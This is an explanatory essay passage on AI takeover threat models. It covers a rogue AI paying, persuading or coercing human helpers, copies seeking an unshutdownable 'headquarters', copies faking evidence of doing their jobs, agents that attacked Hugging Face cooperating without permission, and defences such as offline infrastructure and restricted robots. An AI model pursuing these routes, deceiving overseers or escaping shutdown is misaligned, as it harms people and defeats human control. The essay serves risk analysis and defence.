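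### Paying, persuading and threatening

An AI that cannot do physical work could get people to do it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that a rogue AI would need people for this until robots are as dexterous and common as humans. But the AI could try to win over a dictator, for example, by offering technology in exchange for more data centres and less regulation. Where power is already concentrated, persuading one person may be enough to make millions obey.

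Lee doubted that an AI could recruit many accomplices. It might trick gullible people into sending money, but it would need people willing to work on a project for months or years and hide it from their friends and families. He found it hard to imagine people being that loyal to something that had no friends and could never meet them in person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, by contrast, describes how AI systems might win public support by taking on human traits and encouraging emotional attachment.

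An AI could also pay for much of the help that it would otherwise need loyal people to provide. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent with credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform can pay people for their services, and try persuasion if payment isn't enough. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks such as collecting a package or inspecting a shopfront, and advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the site's success so far as only symbolic, and shows a man in Budapest holding a sign that says an AI hired him.

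Errands like these are much simpler than maintaining a chip factory. AI Impacts thinks winning over *everyone* with the necessary skills, scattered across the world, would be much harder than persuading a few carefully chosen people. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said that once AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible.

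Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly help an AI take control. Among eight billion people, that would be 800,000 helpers, which is plenty if the AI needs a few thousand but far too few if it needs ten million. The helpers would also need the right skills. If 20,000 engineers could repair some essential machine, only two of them would be willing to help at that rate.

An AI that depends on people to keep it running doesn't need most of them to support its aims. A power station technician works for a wage and doesn't know which computers use the electricity. If an AI gained control of the companies and governments that give the orders, the technician could keep working as before, perhaps without knowing that anything had changed. The AI would need knowing accomplices mainly while it was taking control. The millions of people who maintain its infrastructure could stop it only if they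 found out in time and agreed to act.

### Strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that an AI wouldn't even have to be cleverer than people. It could win by numbers, because the computers that developers use to train a model can afterwards run a huge number of copies of it. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second:

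10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The same amount of computing could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research to make themselves cheaper to run. Karnofsky asks us to imagine hundreds of millions of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. We would surely worry about them, even though they had no bodies on Earth.

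People could unplug the servers, so Karnofsky expects the AI copies to look for a "headquarters" where nobody could shut them down. Human allies might rent it in their own names, in return for money or a promise of better treatment after the takeover. Or the copies might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs. From a safe base, they could develop weapons, build robots and recruit more people.

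These figures are estimates that rest on assumptions about AI arriving around 2036. Karnofsky also deliberately assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, so his argument gives no evidence about whether they would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that copies of a model can cooperate without permission, but their aim was far narrower than overthrowing humanity.

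If we grant the assumptions, having more AIs makes up for a lack of genius much better than it makes up for a lack of physical bodies. Another 100 million AI programmers wouldn't repair a power line. Karnofsky's scenario avoids this problem because people build most of the robots and drones, for profit, and connect them to AI. Lee advises caution about doing that.

### Keeping control of the physical world

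Lee recommends keeping the computers that run power plants and pipelines off the internet, and having people on site to operate them. He also wants human operators to keep control of military drones and suggests that self-driving cars might need a manual override. He thinks it will be easier to limit what hostile AI can do than to prevent it from existing.

Lee found the record of past cyberattacks reassuring. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 Ukrainians, but workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. An expert Lee consulted considered this one of the three most significant attacks on physical facilities in 15 years. Lee wrote that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and ten times more damaging, they would be a nuisance and not a threat to humanity's existence. That would mean about 20 attacks a year, each perhaps cutting off electricity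 to two million people. Most governments would call this more than a nuisance, but it would be far short of a takeover.

The estimate assumes that attacks are separate and that workers can repair the damage after each one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND that explored a more coordinated attack. Participants played senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack, and learned about a week into the scenario that uncontrolled AI agents had spread through the world's computer systems. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications and a detailed plan, all of which the country would have to prepare in advance. The exercises can't show that such an attack is likely, since the organisers wrote the scenario, but they suggest that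 Lee's precautions would have to be in place before a crisis.

Robots could weaken those precautions. In 2023 Lee expected any takeover to be gradual and last decades, because robots were too few and too clumsy to be much use to a hostile AI. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a single software update could one day give an adversary, such as a hostile state or a misaligned AI, control of millions of robots. They propose giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. They also suggest keeping general-purpose AI out of robots' control systems and allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station.

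Vermeer and colleagues admit that almost any such restriction has an economic cost, because the same abilities make a robot both dangerous and useful. A company that can replace ten specialised machines and their attendants with one kind of humanoid robot has a strong reason to do so.

### Extinction, control and displacement

Dependence on people protects well against sudden extinction by an AI that plans ahead, but only until machines can do the essential work. It protects much less against an AI that is reckless, expects to be replaced soon or doesn't care what happens to it. RAND's analysis suggests that such an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, even if it caused an unprecedented disaster.

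Dependence on human infrastructure offers much weaker protection against an AI that takes control and keeps people alive to work for it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought human extinction was 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control might be only one to five. Those dates are one person's guess, but it makes sense to expect loss of control to come before extinction, because an AI doesn't need to be self-sufficient to rule. It would still need a motive, and it would have to overcome people who could cut off its power as long as they understood what was happening.

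If AI replaced human workers gradually, people would themselves end AI's dependence on them. Each job a company automates leaves one fewer worker who could strike, and no AI has to plan or conceal this. Kulveit and colleagues add that an economy built around the needs of AI might eventually stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive. By then, people would depend on machines to run the power stations, which would no longer need human workers.
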